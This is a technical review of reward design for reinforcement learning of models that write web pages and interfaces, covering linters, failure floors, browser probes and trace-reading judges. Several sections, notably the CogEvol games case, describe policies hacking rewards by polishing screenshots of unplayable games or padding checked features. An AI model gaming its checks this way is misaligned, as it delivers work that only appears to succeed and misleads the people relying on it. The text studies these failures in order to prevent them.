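The execution score r_exec is 1 if the page's code passes a check and −1 if it doesn't. GPT-5 sets the static score r_static from a full-page screenshot. For the interactive score r_interact, a browser agent running on GPT-4o picks up to three important controls, operates them and counts how many respond correctly. Xiao and colleagues limited the number of controls because such agents often fail, and an agent's failure looks the same as a fault in the page.

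The execution check uses a linter, a program that inspects code for violations of fixed rules, and doesn't run the page. Xiao and colleagues chose a linter because browsers tolerate many HTML mistakes. The rules in the first version of the paper (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) include alternative text for every image, double quotes around attribute values and a declared page language. The check can therefore fail a working page because one image lacks alternative text, and it can pass a page whose script throws an exception as it loads.

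The linter also has more influence than its weight of 0.1 suggests. The other two scores are only computed for pages that pass, so a page that fails presumably gets −0.1 in total, however good it looks. Every page that passes gets the same 0.1, so when GRPO compares the pages in a group, the ranking of passing pages depends only on the screenshot and the controls. A JavaScript error affects the reward only if it spoils the screenshot or stops one of the tested controls from working.

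The ablation replaced this reward with a score from a model that grades only the HTML code, not the rendered page. The evaluation used OpenDesign, Xiao and colleagues' benchmark of 840 page requests. Its metrics are a static score out of 100 and the average number of successful interactions per page.

| Model and training | Static score | Successful interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, imitation only | 78.13 | 0.62 |
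| 4B, then GRPO with code-reading judge | 79.03 | 0.71 |
| 4B, then GRPO with full reward | 81.92 | 1.04 |
| 7B, imitation only | 78.45 | 0.70 |
| 7B, then GRPO with code-reading judge | 78.24 | 0.72 |
| 7B, then GRPO with full reward | 81.19 | 0.94 |

(The static scores are sums of the three published sub-scores.)

The full reward did better on both measures, and the relative gain was much larger for interactions. That is encouraging for interaction probes, which had a weight of only 0.1. But the ablation removed the screenshots, the linter and the browser agent together and also changed the grading instructions, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The benchmark also uses the same two scoring agents as the training, which gave the full reward an advantage.

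Xiao and colleagues also had people compare the trained models' pages with those of other models on 100 requests. AesCoder won more than 55% of comparisons with two open models of about 30 billion parameters and close to 50% against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This avoids the main weakness of WebGen-R1's human check, because people evaluated pages produced after training, when the policy could have learned to exploit the judge.

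## Different penalties for different failures: Interaction-as-a-Judge and a generative-interface harness

AesCoder's linter and WebGen-R1's build gate each give every failing page the same value, whatever went wrong. Two systems from October 2026 vary the penalty with the failure instead. One gives failures fixed negative rewards, all lower than the scores from its learned reward model. The other gives failures graded scores between 0 and 0.15 and scores working pages higher.

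### Fixed rewards below a learned score

In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3.5-9B to build websites. The reward comes from a reward model that they had trained on people's choices between pairs of sites. A script opens each new site in a browser and operates randomly chosen controls, clicking buttons and typing stock phrases into text fields. The reward model receives a video of the session and a list of the actions, but not the code, and returns a single number.

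Sites that fail get a fixed reward instead:

| Failure | Reward |
|---|---|
| The policy submits no build | −5 |
| The build fails | −4.5 |
| The environment that hosts the site crashes | −4 |
| The site fails to render | −3.5 |

A working site gets the reward model's score, less a penalty if the output comes close to the length limit.

Chi and colleagues set these floors by hand because they had removed all failed sites from the reward model's training data. Without examples showing that an error screen is worse than a dull home page, the model could give a broken site almost any score.

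Giving failures zero, as the hard gates do, wouldn't have been safe either. The reward model's training depends only on the difference between two sites' scores. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so zero has no special meaning. If ordinary working sites scored −1, a failure scored zero would outrank them, and the policy would learn to produce broken sites. The floors have to be below the scores that working sites get.

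The floors follow the order of the pipeline, and a site earns half a point for each step. This is a rough measure of how close the site is to working. A site with a missing import fails to build and gets −4.5, even if adding one line would fix it. A site that builds but shows nothing because most of its logic is wrong gets −3.5, although it is much further from a usable page. The value for a crash is also debatable, since an overloaded server could cause one as easily as the site could.

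### What the training run shows

Chi and colleagues trained the policy for one pass over about 14,000 prompts, with eight attempts at each. They used DAPO without its resampling of uninformative groups and computed the advantage as GRPO does. They left out games, which are hard to play well by clicking at random. For comparison, they trained a second policy with a reward model that reads only the code.

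On 600 test prompts, 81.3% of the second policy's sites built successfully, compared with 88.5% for the policy trained with the interaction reward. The interaction-trained policy also wrote 35.7% less code. If each prompt produced one site, the difference in builds is 43 sites, which is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. But Chi and colleagues trained with a single random seed, so repeating both runs might give a larger or smaller difference.

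The floors can't explain this improvement, because both runs used them. Code length is a more likely explanation. Reward models that take code as input tend to give longer code higher scores, and longer code has more places to break. Code length can't directly affect the score when the reward model is given only a recording.

A third policy was trained on what Chi and colleagues call a "build reward". Both reward models gave it lower scores after training. If the reward was only for building successfully, as the name suggests, this is some evidence that training on error signals alone can make sites worse. None of the three runs tested the learned reward without the floors.

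The main quality result compares the interaction-trained policy with the untrained base model. The judge was automatic, and Arena, the company whose users voted on the website pairs, had calibrated it to its own data. The win rate rose by 6.7 percentage points, counting only sites that built and rendered. Chi and colleagues argue that this understates the benefit because it ignores the reduction in failures. That would be true if the trained policy fails less often than the base model, but the 7.2-point reduction they cite is relative to the policy trained with the code reward. Excluding failures can also distort the comparison, since the remaining sites may come from easier prompts. Chi and colleagues describe the two trained policies as comparable in quality, so the clearest advantages of the interaction reward over the code reward are fewer failed builds and shorter code.

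### One zero for every failed check

*When Interfaces Speak* (2026) started with a hard gate and later replaced it. Its pages are small interfaces that an agent creates during a task. Suppose a user asks to change a flight booking but leaves out some details. One model searches the airline's database. A second model writes a React component that shows the available flights and asks for the missing details. The first model then uses the answers to update the booking. Both are 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, but reinforcement learning trains only the model that writes the interface.

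The judge in this system receives the code and an ARIA snapshot, a text list of the headings, controls and labels on the rendered page, so it can easily miss overlapping text or an ugly layout. A visual judge's score could replace this judge's score in the formula without changing how the formula treats failures.

The initial reward was

r = g · Q

Q = (0.35·q₁ + 0.35·q₂ + 0.15·q₃ + 0.15·q₄) / 5

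The judge compares the interface with one that completed the same task and gives four grades from 0 to 5, for functional equivalence (q₁), completeness of features (q₂), correctness of the implementation (q₃) and fit with the user's task (q₄). The gate g is 1 if the code passes the structural checks, the interface renders and the judge returns a valid answer. Otherwise it is 0.

Like the other hard gates, this reward gave no signal when a whole group failed. It also gave high scores to some interfaces that looked plausible but couldn't collect the right answers. One interface in the benchmark runs had this kind of fault: the user wanted to select two hotels, but it offered radio buttons, which allow only one choice. Such a page builds and renders without logging any errors.

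### Auditing the reward against real outcomes

An interface should ultimately be judged by whether the database ends up in the correct state. Checking this requires a simulated user to operate the page, the first model to act on the answers, and a program to compare the database with the target. This takes too much computation to do for every training attempt, so *When Interfaces Speak* runs the full test on a sample and uses the results to correct a reward that takes less computation.

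The audit treats a reward of at least 0.5 as a prediction that the task will succeed. Claude Opus 5 then looks for failed tasks with high rewards and successful tasks with low ones. It reads the judge's reasons and the complete record of each case, and proposes changes to the judge's instructions and the scoring rules. Before accepting a change, it rescores stored interfaces under the new rules. Because the interfaces haven't changed, any difference in their scores must come from the new rules. For rules that a program can apply, the checks included a replay of 1,618 stored attempts.

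There were two rounds of revision. The first put upper limits on the judge's grades when it found particular defects:

| Defect | Highest grade allowed |
|---|---|
| Empty page, error page or no usable control | 0 in all four dimensions |
| No reachable function for submitting the answers | 1 for equivalence and task fit |
| Required controls missing | 4, 3 or 2 for completeness, depending on how many |
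| Wrong, constant or omitted values submitted | 3 for equivalence and task fit |
| Broken control wiring | 3 for correctness, and 3 for task fit if it blocks the task |
| Harmful invented facts | 2 for task fit |
| Contradicts the evidence or uses the wrong language | 3 for task fit |

These limits make the judge's verdict depend on specific defects, which should be easier to check than a general impression of quality. A grade of 5 without supporting evidence also dropped to 4.5.

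Some of the caps look too generous, however. With the initial weights, an interface that cannot submit anything but otherwise earns full marks scores (0.35·1 + 0.35·5 + 0.15·5 + 0.15·1)/5 = 0.60. That still counts as a predicted success, although the task cannot succeed. An interface that always submits "Economy" when the user needs "Premium Economy" could get 0.80. In practice, a judge that notices these faults would probably lower its other grades too, but a weighted average still lets good grades in one dimension make up for a fatal defect in another.

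### The final ladder

The second round produced the final reward. The first matching rule below determines its value.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Judge error, transient rendering error or missing reference evidence | 0 (masked) |
| No code to extract | 0 |
| Format check fails | 0.02 |
| Code is incomplete | 0.05 |
| Code uses an icon that the package doesn't contain | 0.05 + 0.05·(1 − s) |
| Rendering fails | 0.10 |
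| Page renders, but its ARIA snapshot has fewer than 400 characters | 0.15 |
| Anything else | 0.20 + 0.80·Q·A |

In the icon rule, s is the share of icon imports that the code uses but the package lacks. A in the last row is an accessibility multiplier:

A = 1 − 0.5·min(1, P)

P = (0.110·s₁ + 0.055·s₂ + 0.056·s₃) / 0.221

Here s₁ is the share of labels that aren't plain text strings, s₂ is the share of overlong labels (more than five words or 39 characters), and s₃ is the share of drop-down menus without a properly linked label. These defects matter partly because the simulated user finds controls by their names.

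*When Interfaces Speak* gives two worked examples. An interface with Q = 0.80 and no accessibility defects has A = 1, so its reward is 0.20 + 0.80·0.80 = 0.84. An interface with perfect quality grades and every possible accessibility defect has P = 0.221/0.221 = 1 and therefore A = 0.5, so its reward is 0.20 + 0.80·0.5 = 0.60. In a milder case, where three of nine labels aren't plain strings and there are no other defects, P is about 0.17 and A about 0.92, so an interface with Q = 0.80 gets roughly 0.79.

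Because the last row starts at 0.20, no failure can score higher than an interface that reaches the quality score, even if the judge gives that interface the lowest possible grades. The new starting point also means that an interface reaches the audit's 0.5 threshold at Q·A = 0.375, whereas the initial formula required Q = 0.5. Unless the judge became stricter, the final reward therefore predicts success for some interfaces that would have fallen below the threshold under the initial one.

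Two of the rules could produce misleading rewards. The 400-character rule is meant to catch pages with almost no content, but a heading, one menu and a submit button can easily take fewer than 400 characters in an ARIA snapshot. Such a page may be a good interface if the user needs to answer only one question, yet it gets 0.15. The icon rule uses a proportion, so a policy can raise its reward by importing more valid icons without removing the broken one. One bad icon out of two gives 0.075, and one out of ten gives 0.095. Removing the bad icon would usually raise the reward far more, but only if the rest of the page works.

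Masking applies when the measurement fails for reasons that may be unrelated to the page, such as a temporary renderer fault or an error from the judge. Masking normally excludes such attempts from the update, so the zero is just a placeholder. The published formula specifies only the zero, though. If that zero is included in the group's average, a good interface that met a temporary fault scores lower than one that can never render. Anyone copying the formula should remove masked attempts before computing the mean and standard deviation.

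### What the audited reward gained

*When Interfaces Speak* tested the trained models on 300 tasks from ten databases not used in training, with three sessions per task. A session succeeds only if the database ends up exactly right. Fine-tuning both models on successful examples raised the average success rate from 3.22% to 27.67%. Reinforcement learning with the final reward then added 75 successes across the 900 sessions, raising the rate to 36.00%. Claude Opus 5 reached 31.56% in the same system.

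Two other policies were trained from the same fine-tuned model, one with the initial reward and one with the reward from the first audit round. Both did worse than the policy trained with the final reward. This is some evidence that the audits helped, but the revisions changed the judge's criteria, the values for failures and the treatment of accessibility, so the comparison can't show how much the ladder contributed. The first model stayed fixed during reinforcement learning, so the gain from that stage comes from better interfaces.

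The evaluation is more independent of the training judge than WebGen-R1's was, because a program compares the final database with the correct one. But DeepSeek V4 Flash was the judge in training and also played the user in the evaluation, where it could read the interface's source code. A policy might therefore have learned to write interfaces that this model can easily operate.

The trained system still failed often. In a separate count of one session per task, 123 of its 300 sessions had no valid interaction with the interface, compared with 82 for Claude Opus 5. The trained system did better only in sessions with a valid interaction, where it completed 61% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5 completed 43%. The simulated user may have caused some of the 123 failures, and without the same count from before reinforcement learning, it is impossible to tell whether the ladder reduced them.

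### Smaller deductions and penalties that add up

*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses much smaller deductions for a model that writes code for SVG images. The model loses 0.1 if the image fails to render and 0.05 if the code has a syntax error. A successful render also earns a bonus of 1, so a failed render scores at least 1.1 lower than a clean one, mostly because it misses the bonus. The syntax deduction matters more when the image renders despite the error. It then acts as a tie-breaker, much like WebGen-R1's bonus for a clean log.

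*MM-Zero* also reduces the number of groups in which every attempt fails. Before training the image writer, it tests each image description with four attempts and keeps those that render between 25% and 75% of the time. Most groups should then contain both successes and failures, so graded floors are needed less often. However, this filter also removes the hardest descriptions from that round of training.

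Penalties can also depend on the number of errors. *CommerceVibe* (2026) trains a model to write shopping adverts as HTML. Malformed code gets a negative reward, and a hard gate rejects rendered adverts that are empty or lack a required product image. An advert that passes still loses reward for each serious layout error, such as overflowing text. Fixing two of three errors therefore raises the reward, which it wouldn't under WebGen-R1's all-or-nothing bonus.

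*WebUIProof* (2026) adds a penalty term to a weighted sum of the visual score, the results of a browser agent's interaction tests and a bonus for richer code. Unlike a floor, which ignores the other scores, this penalty lets a page with an error beat an error-free page if its other scores are high enough. That leniency is useful for a missing icon, but it could be a mistake for an exception that stops the checkout from working.

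### How the gaps change the advantage

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the exact floor values matter much less. Suppose seven sites in a group of eight fail to build and the eighth builds but doesn't render. With the floors in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, the rewards are −4.5 and −3.5, and the advantages are −0.38 and 2.65. The generative-interface harness would produce the same advantages from rewards of 0.05 and 0.10. A hard gate would also produce them if the eighth site worked perfectly.

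This gives the policy a training signal when a hard gate would give none, but the update reinforces a site that fails to render just as strongly as it would reinforce the group's only success. It can also turn a trivial difference into a strong signal. If all eight interfaces contain one bad icon and differ only in how many valid icons they import, the update trains the policy to import more icons. If all eight fail at the same stage with the same reward, the group still provides no signal.

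Groups with nothing but failures were probably rare in the run by Chi and colleagues. If failures were independent, then even at the higher of the two failure rates, 18.7%, almost no group of eight would fail entirely, but about 81% of groups would contain at least one failure. The gap between the floors and the scores of working sites therefore probably mattered more than the gaps between floors.

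The table shows why, using a hypothetical group of eight sites. Six work and score 0, 0.4 and so on up to 2.0, one fails to render, and one fails to build. In the last column, both floors are three points higher, with the same gap between them.

| Site | Advantage with floors at −3.5 and −4.5 | Advantage with floors at −0.5 and −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best working site | 1.00 | 1.39 |
| Worst working site | 0.11 | −0.46 |
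| Fails to render | −1.44 | −0.93 |
| Fails to build | −1.88 | −1.85 |

The pressure against failed builds hardly changes. But the lower floors shrink the gap between the best and worst working sites by more than half, and they do the same to the gap between the two failures. A single zero causes the same compression under a hard gate, and even lower floors make it worse. Higher floors avoid this, but they bring back the risk that a poor working site will score below a broken one, because the reward model's scores have no lower bound.

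The harness has less of this problem because its quality score is bounded. Suppose another group of eight has six working interfaces with quality scores from 0.4 to 0.9, one that fails to render and one with incomplete code. Under the initial reward, both failures get an advantage of −1.53. The final reward gives them −1.51 and −1.68, so it barely separates them when working interfaces are present. The final reward also shrinks the advantage gap between the best and worst working interfaces by about 16%, from 1.57 to 1.32, mainly because it compresses quality scores to between 0.20 and 1.

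With an unbounded reward model, the compression can get worse during training. As the policy improves, working sites score higher while the floors stay the same, so each remaining failure lies further from the rest of its group. A designer could counter this by raising the floors along with the scores, for example by keeping them a fixed distance below the lowest score among recent working sites.

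## A browser test added to the judges' scores: CogEvol

The floors and penalties in the previous section mostly apply to pages that fail to build or render. A page can also load without errors and look finished but fail to respond to anything its user does. *CogEvol*, which appeared in August 2026, describes a reward that catches such pages by operating their controls in a browser during training. It also reports the results of the same training without this test.

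The *CogEvol* team trained two models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, to turn a short course description into slides or a self-contained interactive page. The interactive pages include simulations, diagrams, games, code playgrounds, 3D visualisations and structured lessons. A simulation might let a student set the launch angle of a ball with a slider and watch its flight on a canvas, an area of the page that scripts draw on. The team trained both models to imitate 53,687 verified examples, then applied GRPO to slides and afterwards to interactive pages, with eight attempts per prompt. CogEvol, the company behind the models, has released the weights of the smaller model.

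### The five terms of the reward

The reward for an interactive page is

R = 1 − (0.4·d_vis + 0.3·d_con + 0.1·d_tab + 0.1·d_mob + 0.3·d_int) / 1.2

Each d is a defect score between 0 (no fault) and 1.

| Term | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality, d_vis | 0.4 | Layout, readability and aesthetics of the desktop screenshot |
| Content, d_con | 0.3 | Fidelity to the request, teaching value and scientific correctness |
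| Tablet view, d_tab | 0.1 | Content that vanishes, collides or scales badly compared with the desktop view |
| Mobile view, d_mob | 0.1 | The same faults on a phone-sized screen |
| Interactivity, d_int | 0.3 | The share of the page's controls that an interaction probe could not confirm as working |

A vision-language model with 27 billion parameters supplies the first four scores. For the content score, it also reads the page's code without the styling to check that the page contains the control the prompt asked for. The weights add up to 1.2, and the probe determines a quarter of the reward. A page with defects of 0.3, 0.4, 0, 0.5 and 0.25, in the order of the table, gets a reward of 1 − 0.365/1.2, or about 0.70.

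The formula has no term for console messages or exceptions. A script error lowers the reward only through its effects, such as a missing diagram or a button that does nothing. A harmless React warning therefore doesn't change the reward, whereas in WebGen-R1 it removes the whole clean-log bonus.

### How the probe decides that a control works

The probe uses Playwright to open each page in Chromium, find its buttons, sliders, menus and canvases, and operate them. Its first version compared the page's visible text and layout before and after each action. This worked for ordinary pages but often failed for simulations. In the ball example, a clock next to the canvas might tick whether or not the slider works, and the probe would have counted the tick as a response to the slider.

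The current version of the probe records the type, coordinates and colour of each operation a script uses to draw on a canvas. A control counts as working if operating it produces drawing operations that the probe hasn't recorded before. Because an animation constantly produces new operations, the probe first records what the page draws during a fixed interval without input, then counts only the excess over that baseline as a response. For 3D scenes, it compares samples of the picture from before and after an action.

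Some pages stay empty until the user presses Start. The probe first finds and presses start and "next step" buttons, then takes the screenshot for the judges. It skips controls it cannot sensibly operate, such as cards that the user must drag to the right slot, and leaves them out of the statistics.

This test checks whether a page reacts, not whether it reacts correctly. If the slider makes the ball fly backwards, it still passes because the canvas changes. One of the four signals behind the interactivity score is the number of event handlers on the page, which a policy could raise by adding handlers that do nothing. The test also skips some controls, so a card-sorting game whose cards cannot be dropped anywhere may not lose any points.

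The probe is fairly fast. Rendering a page, including the screenshots and the probe, takes an average of 7.5 seconds for pages by the 4B base model and 13 seconds for those by the 27B model. Judging then takes roughly 35 and 60 seconds, respectively. Scoring a batch of 64 pages takes 55 or 81 seconds, within the 120 seconds that the team allowed per training step. A browser agent that interprets what it clicks would take from five minutes to tens of minutes per page.

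The probe is also more consistent than the judges. When the team scored 500 pages three times each, the interactivity score stayed the same for 93% of pages, compared with 81% for layout and 56% for scientific correctness.

### Which pages get zero

Since a good-looking page with no working controls would still get a middling weighted average, a hard gate sets the reward to zero in four cases:

- The probe operated every control it could, and nothing on the page changed.
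- A simulation's canvas is still a large uniform area after the probe has pressed Start.
- The canvas is blank in the tablet or mobile view.
- A game has a single operable control, and it never changes the page.

The last case is typical of a title screen with a start button that doesn't work. A page with one broken control among several working ones doesn't trigger the gate and loses only part of its interactivity score.

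Before reinforcement learning, the gate rejected about 22.5% of the smaller model's pages and 12.5% of the larger model's. At these rates, many groups of eight probably contained a rejected page, whose zero score would have compressed the advantages of the group's working pages.

### What happened to games without the probe

The reward originally had no probe or gate, and all its terms were based on still images. The team trained the 4B model on interactive pages three times with this version. The first run used few game prompts and left the game score unchanged. For the third run, the team made games a third of the training batch because they were the weakest type. The game score then fell by 12.1 points out of 100, while the other page types that had received extra weight improved.

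The team concluded that the policy was hacking the reward. A game's opening screen can look excellent in a screenshot even if the game is unplayable, so the policy could raise its reward by polishing that screen and neglecting the rest. The effect of the extra game prompts fits this explanation, since more practice under a sound reward should have improved the games.

To test the explanation, the team added the probe and the gate and retrained from the same checkpoint with the same data and schedule. Games now improved by 5.8 points, and the overall score rose from 54.2 to 61.7.

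The published game scores are slightly inconsistent. The results table shows a 6.5-point rise, from 48.0 to 54.5. Elsewhere, *CogEvol* gives the 4B model trained on the old reward a game score of 37.3, which would be a fall of 10.7 points from 48.0. On either set of figures, the new reward produced a game score 17 or 18 points higher than the old one.

That gap is probably real, but the improvement over the starting checkpoint is less certain. The benchmark contains 60 games, and each model gets one attempt at each. If scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points across games, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 5.5 points. A gain of 6 points could easily be noise, while a gap of 17 is about three standard errors. Another 4B run with the new reward, trained on slides and pages together, reached 53.6 on games, so the better result doesn't depend on a single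 run.

The rise from 54.2 to 61.7 compares the model before and after training. Part of it would probably have happened under the old reward too, but it is impossible to tell how much without an overall score for the 4B model trained on that reward.

### The larger model's two versions

For the 27B model, both versions have published scores on every page type. The new reward assigned all the scores in this table.

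| Page type (number of pages) | Before | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations (197) | 62.8 | 64.7 | 64.4 |
| Structured lessons (133) | 60.5 | 67.2 | 66.1 |
| Diagrams (72) | 62.1 | 66.0 | 64.4 |
| Games (60) | 54.6 | 18.8 | 57.6 |
| 3D visualisations (20) | 58.8 | 57.6 | 64.8 |
| Code playgrounds (18) | 50.7 | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| All (500) | 60.5 | 59.6 | 63.7 |

The old reward lowered the game score by almost 36 points. When the team scored the same model with the old, picture-based judge, the drop appeared to be 9.7 points. If the games that passed the gate averaged 60, about two thirds of all games must have scored zero.

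The version trained with the probe and the gate scores higher overall only because of games. On the other 440 pages, it averages 64.5, while the version trained on the old reward averages 65.1 and leads on four of the six page types. So the probe and the gate prevented a severe failure on games, but there is little sign that they improved the model's other pages.

Code playgrounds scored lower under the new reward, at 53.6 against 59.1. The team doesn't know whether the pages got worse or the new reward is too strict about code. Strict scoring alone can't explain the gap, because the same scorer graded both versions. Training under a badly calibrated code score could still have lowered quality. But with only 18 pages, two that failed completely instead of scoring 60 would lower the average by almost 7 points.

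### Would the probe have been enough without the gate?

The team added the probe and the gate at the same time, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but the formula gives some idea of what each contributes. The table shows three hypothetical games, assuming that the old reward gave its remaining terms the same relative weights.

| Game | Still pictures only | With the probe | With the probe and the gate |
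|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive, nothing responds | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Attractive, half the controls respond | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Plain, everything responds | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

(The attractive games have a defect score of 0.2 on every term except interactivity, and the plain one has 0.5.)

Under the old reward, the dead game scores much higher than the working one. The probe alone puts the working game slightly ahead, but it would fall behind again if it looked a little worse. The gate ensures that the working game scores higher than the dead one. Even with the gate, though, the half-working game still scores higher than the plain game that works. A larger weight for interactivity would fix that but would also make the reward more sensitive to the probe's mistakes.

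Giving appearance too little weight also causes problems. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* describes a reward in which a browser agent plays each page for up to eight turns and model judges score the results. This reward gives appearance less weight than CogEvol's does. Training on it raised the functionality of mini-games from 56.1 to 60.5 but lowered their aesthetics from 81.5 to 71.3. Subtracting a penalty when a page looked clearly worse than a reference page brought aesthetics back to 82.3, but functionality fell to 58.2.

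That reward also uses graded caps where CogEvol gives a score of zero. A blank or crashed page can score at most 10 out of 100, a page with no meaningful working interaction at most 20, and a game whose central mechanic is blocked at most 60. Bad pages can therefore still get different scores, but the caps depend on a judge noticing the defect. No one has published a comparison of these caps with a zero gate on the same data.

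### Evidence beyond the training reward

All the CogEvol scores above come from a benchmark that uses the training reward as its scorer. This favours the models trained on the new version, because their training used the same probe. The final 27B model didn't trip the gate on any of the 500 pages, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 did on 19 and GPT-5.4 on 13. The 27B model's pages may be more dependable, or it may have learned which responses the probe checks for.

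EE-Eval, an outside benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Interactivity* (Wang, Wang and Wen, 2026), tests how well models create interactive explanations of 127 computer science topics. A language model reads each page's code and extracts the states the page can be in and the actions that lead from one to another. The score measures how closely this structure matches an ideal one. In the CogEvol team's replication, the 27B model trained on the new reward scored 57.50, slightly below the 57.96 scored by the same model trained on the old reward.

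A difference of 0.46 points is very small, and EE-Eval scores the code without running it, so a page can score well for interactions that fail in the browser. The team therefore also opened every page in Chrome and counted those that produced no console or page errors. The model trained on the new reward produced 123 error-free pages out of 127, and its twin produced 116. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. If the gap is real, training on the pages' behaviour also reduced runtime errors, even though the reward never counted them.

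The team's own testers tried out whole courses made by a build from before the change and by the final 27B model.

| Result | Earlier build (24 pages) | Final model (30 pages) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully usable | 14 (58.3%) | 20 (66.7%) |
| Partly usable | 4 (16.7%) | 7 (23.3%) |
| Unusable | 6 (25.0%) | 3 (10.0%) |

The testers could start all eight games in the second round. These results agree in direction with the benchmark results, but the samples are small and the prompts differed between the rounds. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.16 for the difference in unusable pages, so chance could explain it.

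A larger check compared the reward with human ratings of 128 pages. The visual and content judges alone had a Spearman correlation of 0.741 with the ratings. Adding the viewport terms, the probe and the gate raised this only to 0.749 and lowered the Pearson correlation from 0.715 to 0.675. The team attributes most of this drop to 18 pages that the gate had set to zero, because the rater scored 13 of them above zero.

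Those ratings support the gate fairly well. The 18 pages averaged 0.32 out of 5, compared with about 1.25 for the whole sample, so the rater also rated them nearly worthless. The Pearson correlation probably fell because the gate moves these pages much further from the rest than the rater did.

The probe may still be necessary despite the small gain in rank correlation. The smaller model's pages in the sample were generated before reinforcement learning, which could have trained it to exploit the judges. Judges can agree well with people on such pages and still be easy to exploit once a policy trains against them for hundreds of steps, as happened with the games.

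### When the test itself is wrong

Automated checks also reject good pages, and the team found a large example while preparing its training data. It ran 117,309 pages from an earlier production model through a browser probe, which found serious failures in 25,475 of them. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote new pages for 24,937 of the failed requests, but only 17,561 of the new pages passed the same probe.

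When the team examined the rejected pages, it found a mistake in the check for whether a page had controls. The check recognised only the kind of identifiers that sliders use, so valid simulations with drop-down menus or checkboxes failed. A corrected check readmitted 4,412 pages, about 60% of those rejected. The mistake had probably also inflated the count of failures among the original pages.

The slide data had a similar problem. In one test, a strict format check accepted 92 of 120 slides. Automatically tidying the format first raised this to 118, so 26 of the 28 rejections had been unnecessary.

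A false alarm in data preparation wastes an example that an audit can recover, but the same mistake in a hard gate would have changed what the model learned. Every simulation with a drop-down menu would have scored zero, and GRPO would have trained the policy to use sliders instead. The final probe avoids one source of false alarms by skipping controls it cannot operate, but *CogEvol* gives no false alarm rate for the gate during training. The closest substitute is the 18 gated pages with human ratings, which are too few to rule out a rate of several percent.

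Browser tests that a model writes for each page can be much less reliable. Wang and colleagues had a language model write Playwright scripts to test interactive explanations and compared the results with human ratings. On their main set of pages, the correlation with the overall rating was −0.60, so pages that did better in the tests tended to get worse ratings from people. They suspect, but didn't test, that the scripts broke easily on complex pages, including good ones. A reward that relied on those scripts would have favoured the pages that people liked less.

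## Giving the judge the logs: WebGrader and other trace-reading judges

In this design, the judge reads the user's prompt together with the logs, or a fuller record of what happened in the browser, and the judge rather than a formula decides how much each error matters for what the user asked for. It can therefore distinguish a missing tab icon from a failed network request that loses a visitor's message, whereas counting errors weights them equally.

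Chen, Liu and Zhang (2026) describe a grader of this kind in *WebGrader* and use it to train a small model. A language model writes Playwright scripts for each site, as in the unreliable tests that Wang and colleagues tried, but these scripts mainly collect evidence for a judge to read. The grader is also meant to distinguish its own failures from the site's.

### From a request to a browser trace

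A language model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, first lists the interactions the site must support, such as adding a record to a table. It works only from the user's request, so the policy can't avoid a test by leaving a feature out of the site. For each interaction, the model then writes a test contract that sets out the starting conditions, the steps, the action under test, the evidence to collect and the expected result.

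Next, the model reads the site's source code and the live page, and turns each contract into a Playwright script. While the script runs, the harness (the program that manages the browser) records the attempted actions, screenshots, the state of the page's elements, URL changes, stored data, what persists after a refresh, and console and network events. The judge receives the request, the contract and this trace, and returns a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

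In one of the published examples, a script fills in and submits a form. The page displays a message that the record was "added successfully", but the table has four rows both before and after the submission, and the new record isn't among them. The judge fails the page. A screenshot judge could easily have passed it because of the message, and a fault like this may not log anything to the console.

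### Why some verdicts are inconclusive

A pass requires that the action ran and that the evidence shows the promised result. A fail covers wrong results and sites that don't build, lack the required control or can't carry out the action. The inconclusive verdict is for evaluator faults, such as a browser crash, a timeout that the site didn't cause, a malformed answer from the judge, or a script that can't select the right one from several matching elements.

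Inconclusive tests drop out of the functional score:

I = (total weight of passed tests) / (total weight of tests that passed or failed)

The reward adds an appearance score A, which GPT-5.4-mini assigns on a scale from 0 to 5:

R = 0.7 · 5I + 0.3A

A site with an appearance score of 4 that passes three of four equally weighted tests gets a reward of 3.83 if it fails the fourth. If the browser crashes during the fourth test instead, I is 1 and the reward is 4.70. Counting the crash as a failure would lower the reward by 0.875 points for something the policy didn't do, and GRPO would then favour sites that happened to avoid a crash. *When Interfaces Speak* masks attempts for the same reason, but WebGrader drops only the affected test.

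Dropping inconclusive tests creates a loophole. If a site has three buttons labelled "Save", the script may fail to identify the right one, and a test the site would have failed drops out of the average. The same failure would count against a site with clear labels. The formula is also undefined when every test is inconclusive, so anyone copying it needs a rule for that case.

Chen and colleagues audited the 12,124 verdicts from training. The judge had marked 17.8% of them as inconclusive, but in most of these cases the site lacked a control or behaviour, so the reward counts them as failures. That left 3.1% as evaluator faults. The reclassified cases make up 31% of all failures, so a good part of the reward depends on distinguishing a missing control from one the script couldn't find.

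The remaining inconclusive verdicts had little influence. Treating them all as failures would have lowered the average reward by 0.012. It would have changed the order of at least two sites in 19% of the groups of eight, but the top-ranked site in only 3%.

### How often the grader is right

To measure accuracy, Chen and colleagues built 100 working applications, made several copies of each, and put one fault in each copy. One copy might have a filter that returns the wrong items, and another a form that accepts an invalid password. They developed the grader on 80 of the applications and their faulty copies, and kept the other 20, with their 160 faulty copies, for testing.

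| Grader | Faulty sites caught | Working sites accepted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 20% | 90% | 5.0% |
| Model that operates the site itself | 60% | 80% | 15.0% |
| WebGrader before improvement | 65% | 80% | 13.3% |
| WebGrader | 85% | 95% | 3.9% |

The improvement in the last row came from analysing the early version's mistakes. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed short extra instructions, called skills, and Chen and colleagues kept those that helped on sites that hadn't been used to write them. One skill creates the data a test needs before the test starts, and another makes the script collect evidence before and after the action. Chen and colleagues then froze the grader so that the reward's rules stayed the same throughout training.

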